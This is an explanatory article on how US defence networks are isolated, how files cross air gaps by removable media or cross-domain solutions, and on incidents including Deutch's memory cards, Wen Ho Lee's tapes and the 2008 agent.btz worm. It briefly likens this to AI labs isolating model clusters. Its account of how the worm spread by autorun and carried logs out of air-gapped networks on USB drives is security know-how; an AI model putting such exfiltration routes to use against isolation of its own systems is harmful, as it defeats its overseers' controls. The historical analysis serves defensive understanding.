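# Removable media bans and air-gap workarounds on classified and defense networks

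## How classified networks are kept apart and how files cross between them

Armed forces and intelligence agencies do their secret work on computer networks that have no direct connection to the internet, and they also keep networks of different secrecy levels apart from each other. This protects the data, but people on those networks need files from outside, and much of what they produce is useful only once it leaves. The easiest way to move files across has long been removable media, such as USB drives, memory cards, CDs, DVDs, tapes and portable hard drives. In the US Department of Defense, this practice contributed to two large security failures. A worm reached classified networks in 2008, reportedly on a USB drive, and in 2010 the Army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. Each failure led to a ban, but staff still had files to move.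 Developers of advanced AI face the same difficulty if they isolate the computing clusters that hold their models.

### The three US networks

Most US defence work runs on three networks, each approved for information at a different level of secrecy. NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, handles unclassified email, web services and file transfer. It connects to the public internet through a limited number of controlled access points, according to *SBU IP*, a service description from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks. Filters at the boundary screen web traffic for malware, but there is no air gap between NIPRNet and the internet.

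SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information classified up to Secret. The best public account of its size is *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), testimony that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Teresa Takai, and an intelligence official, Thomas Ferguson, gave to a Senate committee after the WikiLeaks disclosures. They said the Department of Defense built SIPRNet in the mid-1990s to function like a classified internet. By March 2011 it connected about 2,000 defence locations and had 400,000 to 500,000 users in the department, all of whom needed a Secret clearance. Each organisation hosts its own material on a local network and chooses what to share with the others. A search returns links from any connected department or agency whose system grants the searcher access.

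JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret intelligence, including material that requires special approval on top of a clearance. DISA's *Network Services* lists all three networks as data services of a single worldwide system, divided by security level.

Staff call the less classified of two separated networks the low side and the more classified one the high side. The terms are relative, so SIPRNet is the high side to someone on NIPRNet and the low side to someone on JWICS.

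### What an air gap means at this size

Waterfall Security's *Cross Domain Solutions eBook* (2025), a vendor's guide, describes an "air gap" in the traditional sense as the absence of any online connection between a system and anything external, so that data can enter or leave only if somebody carries it. The guide adds that people now also use the term for networks with an indirect connection to the internet.

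SIPRNet does not meet the strict definition of an air gap. DISA's *Secret IP* describes gateways that give users access to federal, intelligence and allied information at the Secret level, and Takai and Ferguson called its connections "physically protected and cryptographically isolated". This means that guards and locks protect the places where people read the data, and encryption protects it on the lines between them. A more workable definition requires only that a protected system have no direct network connection to less trusted networks. By that definition SIPRNet is air-gapped from the internet, and someone on the internet cannot open a direct connection to a SIPRNet machine.

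Official definitions of an air gap give a person a central role. A standard one, reproduced in Synac's *air gap*, requires that two systems have no physical connection and that people move any data between them by hand, under human control, as when someone carries a disk across a room. The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* applies to every US department and contractor handling such systems. One of its entries, which the US standards agency reproduces as NIST's *logical perimeter*, defines a system's perimeter to include everyone who receives its output without a reliable human review, and says the point where that review happens is commonly called the air gap. If a SIPRNet user regularly hands unreviewed disks to a colleague down the corridor, that colleague is for practical purposes inside the perimeter, even without a physical connection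 to the network.

The machines behind an air gap are still connected to each other. Malicious code that gets onto one SIPRNet workstation can spread through a large network, and a cleared user with a search engine can gather far more information than the job requires. Takai and Ferguson conceded that wider use of networks had made it easier for "even a single authorized user" to copy enormous amounts of information. A larger network also has more points where data can cross the gap. A lone computer in a vault has one or two ports to watch, but on a network with about half a million users, every workstation with a working disc drive or USB socket is a possible crossing.

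Mordechai Guri, who studies attacks on isolated systems at Ben-Gurion University, states in *Mind The Gap* (2024) that isolation eliminates all online threats, but he also cites a count of more than 17 families of malware built for air-gapped networks. The entry routes he lists include USB drives and discs, tampered hardware or software from a supplier, and configuration mistakes.

### Why files have to cross

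Some files have to be brought in for security reasons. An isolated computer cannot fetch its own software updates, so administrators must download them elsewhere and install them by hand, according to TechTarget's *air gapping*. If they put this off, the computer keeps flaws that the manufacturer has already fixed. A rule that makes it harder to bring files in therefore also makes it harder to keep the network up to date.

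The rest is ordinary military and engineering work. A drone's camera produces video on one network that commanders want to watch on another. Officers plan a mission on SIPRNet, and someone then has to load the plan into an aircraft or weapon. Allied forces need a current picture of the battlefield but work on their own coalition networks. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Frequently Asked Questions For Cross Domain Solutions* lists airborne sensor video, drone control and the exchange of command data with coalition partners among the uses of its products. The company is describing products it sells, but Takai and Ferguson also named coalition networks and weapons platforms as places where SIPRNet users had to move data. The trade magazine Electronic Design describes a probably more typical case, in which an engineer changes a design, runs a simulation, and must regularly send the results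 to a team on a separate network.

After the WikiLeaks disclosures, the Pentagon set out to stop SIPRNet machines from copying data to removable media. In March 2011, about 12% of the machines could still do so, for operational reasons. Takai and Ferguson called these machines "the few" but gave no total. If there was one machine per user, 12% would be between 48,000 and 60,000 machines.

### Three ways across

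The oldest way to move files between separate networks is to carry them on removable media. Whether the rules treat a disk or tape as removable depends largely on whether it will be carried elsewhere. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks*, written for companies doing classified work, includes discs, memory cards, tapes, flash memory and removable hard drives, but excludes backup tapes and disks unless someone intends to distribute them.

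Carrying files between networks on removable media is sometimes forbidden and sometimes approved. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) lets each part of the department move data this way under its own documented programme. The authorizing official, who formally accepts the risk of running a system, must approve the practice, and any deputy who approves it instead must hold at least the rank of colonel or its equivalent. Only designated people, usually called data transfer agents, may make the transfer. *Request for Data Transfer/Removable Media Approval* (2011), a form from the Pentagon's office-services agency, WHS, has spaces for the requester's signature and for approval by the supervisor and the transfer staff.

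A cross-domain solution is an approved device or service that automates transfers between two networks of different classification. It inspects incoming data and passes on what the rules allow. The Department of Defense distinguishes these transfer systems from access systems, which let a user view several networks from one desk without moving data between them. An access system is enough for someone who only needs to read, but it can't copy a paragraph from one network into a document on another.

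The crudest way to move information between networks is for a person with access to both to read it from one screen and type it into the other, or to print it and carry the paper. Only what the reader can see gets across, which leaves behind any malicious code hidden in the file and any deleted sentences the word processor has kept. Retyping is slow and introduces errors, and nobody can retype a video or a software patch. It also doesn't prevent secrets in the visible text from being copied. Under *trusted download*, a procedure for releasing material from classified systems, even human-readable output needs a review of its sensitivity and markings before it leaves.

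### Up and down

When a file moves up, from the low side to the high side, the risk is malicious code rather than the leak of secrets that can happen on the way down. Suppose an analyst on SIPRNet needs a new road map of some province, which a mapping office has put on NIPRNet. The map is unclassified and everyone on SIPRNet may see it, so moving it up reveals no secret, but the file or the drive it sits on could contain malicious code. The sensible checks are technical. Someone confirms where the file came from, scans it on a machine that belongs to neither network, and makes sure it is a map and not a program disguised as one. Software can do most of this, and whoever runs it doesn't need to know anything about the province.

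The analyst then uses the map to write a two-page report on which roads are passable, for a relief agency that has no access to SIPRNet. A virus scanner will find nothing wrong with the file, but the report could still disclose secrets, for example in a classified header the analyst forgot to remove or a sentence that could only have come from an intercepted phone call. Catching these takes a reader who knows the subject. The Department of Defense calls this reliable human review and defines it as a check, by someone who knows the subject matter, of data going from high to low.

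Under *trusted download*, a reviewer must go through all the data on the disk in readable form, including headers and footers, and open graphs, sound and video in a suitable program. When there is too much data to read in full, the rules permit approved sampling to verify the markings. The printed list of permitted file types on the *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020) from the DCSA, which now oversees contractors' classified systems, includes only plain text, web pages and three image formats. Word-processor files and spreadsheets are absent, presumably because text can go unseen in so many parts of them.

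DCSA requires transfer agents to label anything they make on a classified system at the highest level of data on that system, unless they have completed a procedure for moving data down. If the analyst copies two harmless pages from a Secret system onto a blank disc, the disc is therefore treated as Secret until that procedure is complete. One reason for caution is that the computer may have written more to the disc than its user knows. Guri describes USBCulprit, spyware discovered in 2020 that searches an infected machine for documents and hides them in encrypted form on a USB drive. If someone later plugs the drive into another network, the documents go with it. A drive used repeatedly to carry maps up to a classified network can therefore bring in malicious code and carry secrets out when it returns.

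Write-disable, a setting that stops a computer from copying data onto removable media, makes it harder for secrets to leave the high side. But it does little to stop an infected drive from infecting the machine that reads it.

### Exceptions, workarounds, spills and theft

Because the work requires transfers, the rules allow exceptions, which give a named person or machine formal permission to do what a rule otherwise forbids. A Pentagon checklist item republished as STIG Viewer's *V 245834* (2026) still allows them. Administrators must disable removable media drives on SIPRNet devices unless the local authorizing official approves their use, and approved users must then follow the procedures of US Cyber Command, the military command responsible for defending the networks. Exceptions also cover equipment, so a unit that wants to run a cross-domain solution that isn't on the approved list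 needs a letter of exception and a plan to replace that equipment.

"Workaround" is a broader term for any way of getting work done that avoids a security control, whether or not the organisation has approved it. For example, an office may have approval to send all its files to the one colleague whose machine can still burn discs, and a technician may bring in a USB stick without approval because that colleague is on leave.

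NIST's *spillage* officially defines a spill as the transfer of classified information onto a system not authorised to store or process it, regardless of intent. An approved transfer can therefore cause a spill if the reviewer overlooks a classified paragraph. A technician who carries an unclassified map up to SIPRNet on a banned USB stick has broken a rule but has not caused a spill.

Theft differs from all of these in its purpose. A thief takes data to keep it, sell it or give it to people who have no right to it, whereas an employee who breaks a rule for convenience is usually trying to get a file to a colleague or to another machine at work. The two can look identical at the moment of copying. In December 2010 the Army's Information Technology Agency warned in *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet* that unauthorised transfers "routinely occur" on classified networks through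 removable media, and that they provide one method an insider threat can use. If half an office copies files to discs every day, one more person doing so attracts no attention. Manning's colleagues burned discs for work, and their habit made her theft harder to notice.

Good motives alone are not a legal defence. The Department of Defense's 2015 policy states that nothing in it protects anyone from possible prosecution for "inadvertent or deliberate transmission" of security information to unauthorised people. Guri also groups financial gain, grievance, ideology and unintentional actions together as sources of insider threat. This grouping is reasonable when designing a barrier, which has to stop both careless and dishonest people. It is less useful for explaining why people bypass the barrier, since a faster approved route would remove a technician's reason for carrying a memory stick but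 not a thief's.

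## Disks, tapes and USB drives before 2008

### Shop-bought drives in Afghanistan

In the early 2000s, US Air Force crews in Afghanistan used a single CD to carry flight data from an ordinary computer to one on a closed, classified network, where they finished planning the mission, and then onto the aircraft. When USB drives became common, crews used them in the same way. Justin Henkel, a former Air Force information security specialist, described the practice to the technology news site The Register in October 2026, and Antipov (2026) retold his account in Russian in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*.

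Henkel said it was harder to get a computer or parts shipped from the United States than to buy them locally, so staff bought USB drives in batches in Kabul and other cities. Nobody could vouch for the drives' history before the sale. They were also riskier than the CDs they replaced, because any computer can write to a USB drive, whereas a computer generally can't add anything to an ordinary recordable CD once someone has finished writing it. Malicious code could therefore get onto a drive from one computer and spread to the next.

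Henkel recalls warning commanders about this in the early 2000s, but the practice continued. This is one man's recollection some two decades later, and Antipov names no aircraft or mission that an infected drive affected. *return of the usbthumbflash drive* (Spoo, 2010), a discussion on an aircrew forum, weakly supports his account. One anonymous contributor remembered special operations troops and their air controllers coming to the mission planning office before a raid to load the air tasking order, communications plan and airspace instructions onto thumb drives they wore on neck chains. Others wrote that they still moved flight routes between computers on floppy disks. None mentioned drives from Kabul shops, but the posts make it more plausible that portable media were routine in mission planning.

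### John Deutch's memory cards

The CIA inspectors' report *Improper Handling of Classified Information by John M. Deutch* (Snider and Seikaly, 2000) found that Deutch processed classified information on unclassified computers throughout his time as CIA director, from May 1995 to December 1996. He had technicians to install whatever he needed. They gave him separate classified and unclassified Macintosh computers in his offices, labelled purple for Top Secret and green for unclassified. At his home in Maryland he had only an unclassified computer, with a modem.

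Convenience explains part of this. Deutch liked to have his current work available wherever he was, so the technicians fitted his unclassified computers with readers for removable memory cards. One card stayed in the reader and he carried another. The original plan also included access to the CIA's classified network from his home. A computer specialist recalled that Deutch either saw no need for a classified machine there or was uncomfortable having one. His executive assistant had tried one in his own home, found it difficult and slow, and had it removed after using it once. Snider and Seikaly thought this experience might have influenced Deutch's decision.

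Deutch also avoided the classified network because he didn't trust the people who could see into it, a problem that faster equipment would not have solved. He told the inspectors that he had deliberately written his most sensitive documents on unclassified computers because CIA officials might get into the classified network at night and read them there.

According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Allegations of Breaches of Security* (2000), Deutch kept a daily journal of almost 1,000 pages, which contained classified information. In his earlier posts at the Pentagon, he stored it on floppy disks, which he was known to carry in his shirt pocket. He switched to memory cards at the CIA after he had trouble with the disks. Deutch said he believed the journal was unclassified.

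The CIA discovered the classified files on John Deutch's home computers only because he wanted to keep the computers after he left as director. On 17 December 1996, a security officer visited his Maryland home to list the equipment and check it for classified material. The officer opened six files that appeared sensitive or classified, then stopped. Two memory cards were in their readers, two more were on the desk, and a safe was empty with its drawer open. Specialists examined five computers and eight cards that Deutch had used. They recovered 42 complete classified documents and 32 fragments, some of them Top Secret, from all five computers and three of the cards.

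Deutch told the inspectors he had thought that dragging a file to the trash erased it. The data stays on the disk until something overwrites it, and word processors leave temporary copies that the user never sees. The inspectors had some reason to doubt his explanation, because the specialist who looked after his computers remembered recovering lost files in front of him and explaining how the recovery worked.

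The recovery team found no clear evidence that anyone had obtained the information, though its leader doubted that even months of further analysis would settle the question. CIA investigators considered a burglary more likely than an attack over the internet. Deutch had declined a round-the-clock guard at home, and an intruder could have copied the whole hard drive quickly.

The Attorney General declined to prosecute in April 1999. That August the agency suspended his clearances indefinitely, according to a CIA statement (1999), and the government later revoked them, according to a Clinton Library chronology. The Pentagon's inspectors also traced two laptops on which he had kept the journal. The department had since donated both to Florida A&M University. The inspectors recommended that the Pentagon destroy every hard drive, classified or not, before a computer left the department.

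### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Deutch wanted his own writing within reach, but Wen Ho Lee's reasons for copying files are still in dispute. Lee was a mechanical engineer in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. After he pleaded guilty to a felony in September 2000, Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh gave the Senate the government's account of how he had copied the files.

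*Statement for the Record* (Reno and Freeh, 2000) describes the laboratory's computer system as having a Secure partition for classified work and an Open partition that authorised users could reach from outside the laboratory. The two partitions shared a file store. Scientists often had good reason to move files between them, because the Secure partition had more computing power. They moved unclassified work to the Secure partition, ran their calculations, and brought the results back to the Open partition through a computer called Machine C.

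Lee used the same path for classified files. He saved them with a command that declared them unclassified, sent them through Machine C, and stored them on the open side. The system evidently relied on the user's declaration of what a file contained, and no second person with knowledge of the subject reviewed the file before it reached the open side. Lee still needed a tape drive. In 1993 and 1994, X Division scientists could make tapes only with help from a computer specialist, so he borrowed a colleague's machine in another division. That machine had no access to the Secure partition, but by then the files were also on the open side.

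Lee's downloading took nearly 40 hours, spread over 70 days, and the government put the total at the equivalent of 400,000 pages. The last known tape, from 1997, was easier to make because Los Alamos had begun letting users attach tape drives directly to the secure system. Lee copied the latest data on nuclear testing without moving anything through the open side. The new policy presumably helped people with honest reasons to make tapes, but it also removed the need for a specialist's help, which had been one of the few points where somebody might have asked what a tape was for.

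The FBI suspected that China had obtained design information on the W-88 warhead, and investigators came across the copying while looking into Lee as a suspect. He agreed to a search of his office in March 1999, where they found a printed list of files. A physicist recognised the descriptions as weapons data that should never have been in an unclassified directory. Lee had deleted most of the files in January and February, after the FBI began questioning him, but laboratory staff recovered them from the archive.

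Reno and Freeh insisted that none of this was careless or innocent. They pointed to the classification markings Lee had removed from documents, the deletions, and his attempts to get back into X Division after he lost access, including one at 3:30 a.m. on Christmas Eve. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2000) reported that Lee said he made the tapes to review at home and destroyed them when he lost his clearance. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), Lee confirmed that he had sworn he never intended to pass the tapes to anyone and never let anyone else have access to them.

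The government's evidence on motive had weaknesses. The lead FBI agent had to correct his testimony about what Lee had told the colleague whose computer he borrowed. The agent also admitted overstating the evidence that Lee had sent letters seeking jobs elsewhere, although Reno and Freeh maintained that other evidence showed Lee had sent some. Lee's credibility also suffered when he revealed, just before his plea, that he had copied the tapes, which meant that 14 or more tapes might be missing instead of seven.

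His concealment is good evidence that he knew he was breaking the rules, but much weaker evidence that he meant to help a foreign government. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, as the Congressional Research Service's *China* notes. Still, 70 days of copying goes well beyond the ordinary shortcut someone takes to meet a deadline, so the case is hard to classify as either convenience or theft.

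Sources disagree on whether the files were classified. The Congressional Research Service described the information as not classified at the time, while Reno and Freeh said the Energy Department had told them it was Secret and that this had not changed. Part of the disagreement is about labels. X Division automatically restricted its computer files when they were created, but this was not a formal decision about each file's contents.

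Lee pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts, knowingly keeping a tape of defence information outside X Division without permission. He was sentenced to the 278 days he had already served in pretrial detention, mostly in solitary confinement. The judge, James Parker, apologised to him for "the unfair manner" of his detention, ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reported. In *My Country Versus Me*, Lee recalls that Parker also said he felt led astray by the executive branch. Congress had already reorganised oversight of the laboratories amid wider alarm over Chinese espionage, creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separate agency within the Energy Department that began work in March 2000.

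### The missing disks of 2004

Lee's tapes were outside the laboratory's control for years before it learned they existed. In 2004, Los Alamos had records of two disks but no matching disks.

On 7 July staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser accident partly blinded an undergraduate. The director stopped all work with classified removable media on 15 July, and the next day he suspended all laboratory work he hadn't designated as critical. The Deputy Secretary of Energy then ordered every site in the department to stop using its most sensitive disks, tapes and removable drives until it had counted them.

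GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the disks had never existed. Someone had set up inventory numbers for disks that nobody went on to make, and the employees responsible later falsified the inventory to hide the mistake. No secrets were lost, and there had been no theft or workaround. If the employees had admitted the error, correcting it would probably have taken an afternoon of paperwork.

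Nobody knows what the shutdown cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million. The NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million but acknowledged that this was too high, because it counted a whole unit as idle until all its activities had restarted. Los Alamos hadn't recorded how much time people spent on the shutdown, so GAO could not produce a better figure. Both estimates cover more than the response to the two nonexistent disks, since the director was also responding to the laser accident and a year of other safety and security incidents. The media counts at other sites give a better idea of what media control alone cost. Those sites reported $13.2 million in total, more than a third of it at Lawrence Livermore, the weapons laboratory in California, although most of the figures were estimates.

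Most other sites were working normally again within six weeks. At Los Alamos, low-risk work such as administration had resumed by mid-August, but the last activities did not return to normal until May 2005. A programme to refurbish the Navy's W76 warhead entered production three months late. The laboratory cancelled a training session for international nuclear inspectors, and some of them went into the field without it. Managers said almost all the programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, though some did so by leaving less time to deal with unexpected test results.

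### Vaults, barcodes and diskless computers

During the shutdown, Los Alamos went through every classified disk and removable drive it held. By March 2005 it had destroyed about 15,000 pieces and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central vaults, or libraries, run by a small number of security specialists. The laboratory could therefore do without more than two-fifths of its collection. This reduction was probably the most useful result of the affair, because it left fewer disks that could be lost or copied.

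With a library, scientists borrow disks from a custodian and return them instead of keeping them in office safes. The custodian can check the barcode on each item against the inventory, which makes a real loss easier to notice. Getting a disk takes longer, because the scientist has to walk to the library and wait. The barcode system also depends on accurate inventory entries, as the two nonexistent disks had shown.

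In May 2004, two months before the shutdown, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham had made a more ambitious proposal to move classified desktop work to diskless workstations over about five years. These have a screen and keyboard but no storage of their own. Files stay on a central server in a guarded room, so the user has no disk to carry away or lose. Such a machine would have prevented Lee's direct copying in 1997, but not his transfers in 1993 and 1994, because he made those over the laboratory's network and completed them on someone else's computer.

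Scientists at Los Alamos had little patience with procedure in general. GAO described a long-standing attitude there that the precautions for hazardous experiments were too cumbersome and not really necessary. The NNSA's local manager thought the safety culture was less rigorous than at other Energy Department sites. Those complaints concerned safety, but the same people also had to follow the rules for disks. Laboratory officials said that in both the laser accident and the disk case, employees had ignored procedures and then tried to hide it. In February 2005, the NNSA approved a revised policy that allowed weekly inventories of classified media.

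Despite the vaults, a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from the laboratory in 2006. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) called this the latest in a series of high-profile security incidents spanning almost a decade. The employee had been helping to digitise old records. In October 2006, local police searched her home in a drug investigation and found the material on USB drives and on paper. Her lawyer said she had taken it home to catch up on her work, and she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour the following year.

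If that explanation is right, this was the clearest case at Los Alamos of someone acting for convenience. It also shows a limit of the libraries, which controlled only the disks that the laboratory had registered. A USB drive that someone brings in is not in any inventory, and any computer with a working USB port can copy data to it, even if the computer has no disk of its own. In June 2008, GAO was still calling for long-term strategies to improve the laboratory's security.

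### Stolen drives for sale near Bagram

In April 2006 the Los Angeles Times reported that traders at a bazaar outside the US air base at Bagram, north of Kabul, were selling computer drives stolen from the base, some with classified files still on them. American soldiers then went there to buy drives back.

In January 2008, StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2008) gave a simple economic explanation for the thefts. Troops liked memory sticks because they could quickly load everything they needed for a mission onto them, and they left a lot of them lying about. Afghan cleaning and maintenance staff could easily hide a stick and sell it for five or ten dollars, when a good monthly salary was about a hundred. The thieves generally seem to have wanted the stick and not its contents, which someone had usually erased by the time it went on sale. But erased files can often be recovered, as Deutch's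 computers had shown. Sticks could also be lost without theft. A Swedish officer had recently left one containing classified documents in a computer at an internet café.

According to StrategyPage, the US military responded by starting to issue encrypted memory sticks, which cost more. Encryption prevents anyone who finds or steals a stick from reading its files, but it doesn't stop the malicious code that worried Henkel. Once the rightful user unlocks the stick, the computer can read and write to it like any other. The worm of 2008 reportedly reached the classified networks on a removable drive.

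## The 2008 worm and the first ban, 2008 to 2010

The worm had circulated on the internet for months, causing little alarm, before anyone found it on a classified American network. In June 2008 it appeared on the military computers of a NATO government. Mikko Hypponen, chief research officer at the Finnish security company F-Secure, analysed it and named it agent.btz because his company had already used agent.bty. The fullest account of what followed is Nakashima (2011), *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, a Washington Post article that draws on interviews with two dozen current and former US officials and others who knew about the operation.

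In October 2008 an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) noticed that something on SIPRNet was sending out signals. The analyst's small team, which hunted for suspicious activity on the government's secure networks, concluded after a few days that the breach was serious. The worm was also on JWICS, and nobody could tell how long it had been there. The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, learned of the breach on the afternoon of Friday 24 October, and that evening the agency briefed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the deputy defence secretary and senior members of Congress.

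The signals were requests for instructions, so the team spent the night working out how to answer them and prepared a program that would recognise the signals and order the worm to shut down. On Saturday they loaded a server into a truck, drove it to a nearby DISA office and tested the program there, partly to make sure it wouldn't disturb the software that commanders used in the field. The copy of the worm on the test server stopped signalling.

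Removing the worm took much longer. Staff had to take infected computers off the network, clean them and reformat their hard drives, an effort the military called Operation Buckshot Yankee. New infections declined in early 2009, but the cleaning continued on and off for nearly 14 months, according to Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*. One reason was that nobody had a full list of the machines. General Kevin Chilton headed US Strategic Command, which was then responsible for defending military networks. He said that more than a month after asking how many computers there were and how they were configured, he still had no answer.

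### How the worm spread

Windows computers of the time had a feature called autorun. When someone inserted a disc or drive, Windows looked for a file named autorun.inf and started whatever program the file specified. Software companies liked this because an installer could open as soon as a customer put in the CD.

Agent.btz used the same feature to spread between computers. An infected computer copied the worm onto any USB drive that someone plugged in, along with an autorun file pointing to it. When the user moved the drive to a second computer, Windows started the worm there, and that computer began infecting other drives. The user didn't need to open anything, and neither computer needed a network connection. The technique predated Agent.btz, which was a variant of SillyFDC, a worm that had been around since July 2005. The security company Symantec had put SillyFDC in its lowest risk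 category in 2007.

The air gap could not keep out a worm that spread on removable drives, but it made the worm much less useful to whoever wrote it. To steal documents, agent.btz first had to contact a master computer on the internet for instructions on which files to take and how to send them. SIPRNet and JWICS had only very limited connections to the internet, so the worm's signals probably reached nobody except the NSA. Officials told Nakashima they had no evidence that the worm had ever contacted a master computer or delivered secret documents to an enemy.

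The worm might still have let data out in two ways. It was also on NIPRNet, which connects to the internet, and Defense One's *Encryption may end flash drives' exile for good* (2010) noted that it might have given hackers a way to extract data there. The second way was through the USB drives. Securelist's *Agent.btz*, an analysis by the Moscow-based security company Kaspersky, explains that the worm created a file named thumb.dd on each drive. If it couldn't send its data over the internet, it left the data in that file, and the next infected computer to read the drive copied the file. A drive that went from SIPRNet to an infected machine on NIPRNet could therefore have brought information out across the air gap. MITRE's *Agent.btz* (2017), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists this as a way of taking data out on USB drives. But the file held only a description of the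 infected computer and a log of the worm's activity, which would help someone map a network but would not reveal battle plans stored on it.

In the CBS News broadcast *Cyber War* (2009), James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had given a more alarming version. He said a foreign power had spent several days inside the network of US Central Command, which was fighting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the intruders could read documents and interfere with traffic. The officials who later described the operation did not confirm this, and his account is hard to reconcile with a worm that had almost no way of receiving instructions.

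### How it got in

In August 2010, William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, gave the Pentagon's public account in *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010). He wrote that the infection began when someone inserted an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code then got onto a network run by Central Command and spread through classified and unclassified systems.

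A month later, Lynn gave more detail in a speech, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs LIVE*. He said the worm got in when somebody used a thumb drive to carry data from an unclassified network to a classified one. If that is right, the person was making the kind of transfer staff made every day and did not intend to steal anything.

Lynn also said that until then the department "did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", though some people in it had worried about removable media. Henkel recalled warning commanders about USB drives years earlier. On 11 September 2008, a month before the NSA found the worm, General Walter Sharp, the commander of US forces in Korea, told his personnel in a memo that removable media could lead to inappropriate use between NIPRNet and SIPRNet. Nextgov's *Defense bans use of removable storage devices* (2008) quoted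 the memo.

Officials gave Nakashima a somewhat different story. Afghanistan had the most infections, and they thought a soldier, official or contractor there had probably used a USB drive at an internet café and then put it into a classified machine. One former official said they knew "fairly confidently" that somebody had gone to a public kiosk. Investigators collected thousands of drives and found many of them infected, but they never identified the first one, so the kiosk account is an informed guess.

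Lynn and these officials disagree about where the breach happened, and perhaps about where the drive picked up the worm. But they agree that someone with legitimate access plugged a drive from a less trusted computer into a classified one, and this is well supported.

In the most popular version, a foreign agent left the drive in a car park for an American to find. We Are The Mighty's *The worst cyber attack in DoD history came from a USB drive* tells this as fact. Lynn did not mention a car park in his article or his speech. Securelist quoted the story from an online encyclopaedia in 2014 and said it did not know whether it was accurate. The story may have grown out of Lewis's television interview, in which he said he believed foreign spies had left infected drives where military personnel were likely to pick them up. He did not specify a car park. There is no good reason to repeat the story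 as history without a witness, a document or the drive itself.

In another version of the story, described in Quartz's *Russia's spear phishing tactics in the 2016 election are boring*, Russian agents noticed that American troops bought computer supplies at kiosks near NATO's headquarters in Kabul, and stocked those kiosks with infected drives. Business Insider's *The Russians reportedly once used an ingenious tactic* traces the story to *Dark Territory*, Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwarfare. Henkel remembered staff buying drives in Kabul, which makes the story feasible, and it would fit the large number of infections in Afghanistan. But people sharing drives on crowded bases would also explain that number. Investigators couldn't identify the first infected drive, so they couldn't tell whether it came from a kiosk.

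### Who was behind it

Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the malicious code on the drive. Some people who worked on the clean-up were not convinced. One officer told Shachtman that forensic work was still going on months later without a clear answer. The officer said Russian hackers had used the code before, but was unsure who was responsible this time.

Shachtman himself objected that a spy service would surely have sent something better than a variant of a common worm with little chance of reporting back. An outside security analyst quoted in SC Magazine's *Pentagon official reveals most significant military breach* called Lynn's claim "dubious" for much the same reason. Antivirus companies had been detecting the malware since at least 2007.

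Lynn replied to Shachtman that the worm was "tied to a foreign intelligence service" and refused to discuss the forensic evidence. This claim was weaker than the one in his article, since a worm can be linked to a spy service even if no spy put it on a particular drive. Lynn agreed that the worm was not the most capable threat, but said this proved his point, because if something so limited could compromise the networks, the department needed a new strategy. That is a good argument for better security, but it doesn't help establish who sent the worm.

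The worm's crudeness doesn't rule out a spy service either. Anyone trying to get into an isolated network needs code that travels on removable media, and has little reason to use a sophisticated tool if a simple one will work.

Officials had contradicted each other from the start about whether the worm was aimed at the military. In late November 2008, they told the Los Angeles Times (*Pentagon computer networks attacked*) that the software was apparently designed to target military networks, though they didn't know whether an individual hacker or the Russian government was responsible. Two weeks later, *Cyber security can be gone in a flash* (Beemer, 2008), a commentary by a writer for the Army's information assurance office, called it a general threat and not "some insidious super virus targeting only the U.S. military". The worm's spread around the world fits Beemer's description better,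 although a worm written for one target can easily spread beyond it.

Russia called the allegations "groundless" and "irresponsible". Former officials told Nakashima there was evidence of a Russian role in developing agent.btz, but disagreed about what it was. Some had no doubt that the worm's makers had aimed it at the Defense Department. Others thought Russian organised crime might have written it to gather records worth selling, or that someone else had adapted a Russian program. The military's offensive cyber unit proposed ways to disable the worm on computers outside the military's networks, some of them abroad, but senior officials refused because the worm looked like spying rather than an attack.

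Later evidence pointed more towards Russia. Turla, a sophisticated spying program that Kaspersky investigated from 2013, used the same log file names as agent.btz and the same key to encrypt the logs. Kaspersky did not think this was enough to show a common origin, because the key had been public since 2008 and anyone could have copied it. In December 2016 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security attributed agent.btz to Russian intelligence services in a joint report on Russian hacking. The attribution makes it considerably more likely that a Russian service was behind the worm, but it doesn't show that anyone planted it on the drive that reached Central Command. Agent.btz copied itself onto every USB drive plugged into an infected computer, so it could have reached a base by accident.

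### Infection counts

A figure of 300,000 infected US military computers circulates online. Lynn did not give it in his article, and neither did the officials whom Nakashima and Shachtman quoted. It is possible, since 300,000 would be about 4% of the seven million computing devices Lynn said the military had. But Chilton had difficulty finding out how many computers he was defending, so the figure needs a source before anyone relies on it.

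Another number, 400,000, has a source but refers to different computers. Costin Raiu, Kaspersky's research director, told Reuters in March 2014 that the worm had infected at least 400,000 computers across Russia and Europe, based on detections by his company's antivirus software (Finkle, *Agent.BTZ Spyware Hit Europe Hard after U.S. Military Attack*). That month Securelist published yearly counts of about 63,000 users in 2011, 31,000 in 2012 and 14,000 in 2013. These add up to roughly 108,000, so Raiu's total presumably includes earlier years. Russia had the most detections each year, and the United States was never in the top ten. These are counts of Kaspersky's customers, so we can infer very little from them about the Pentagon.

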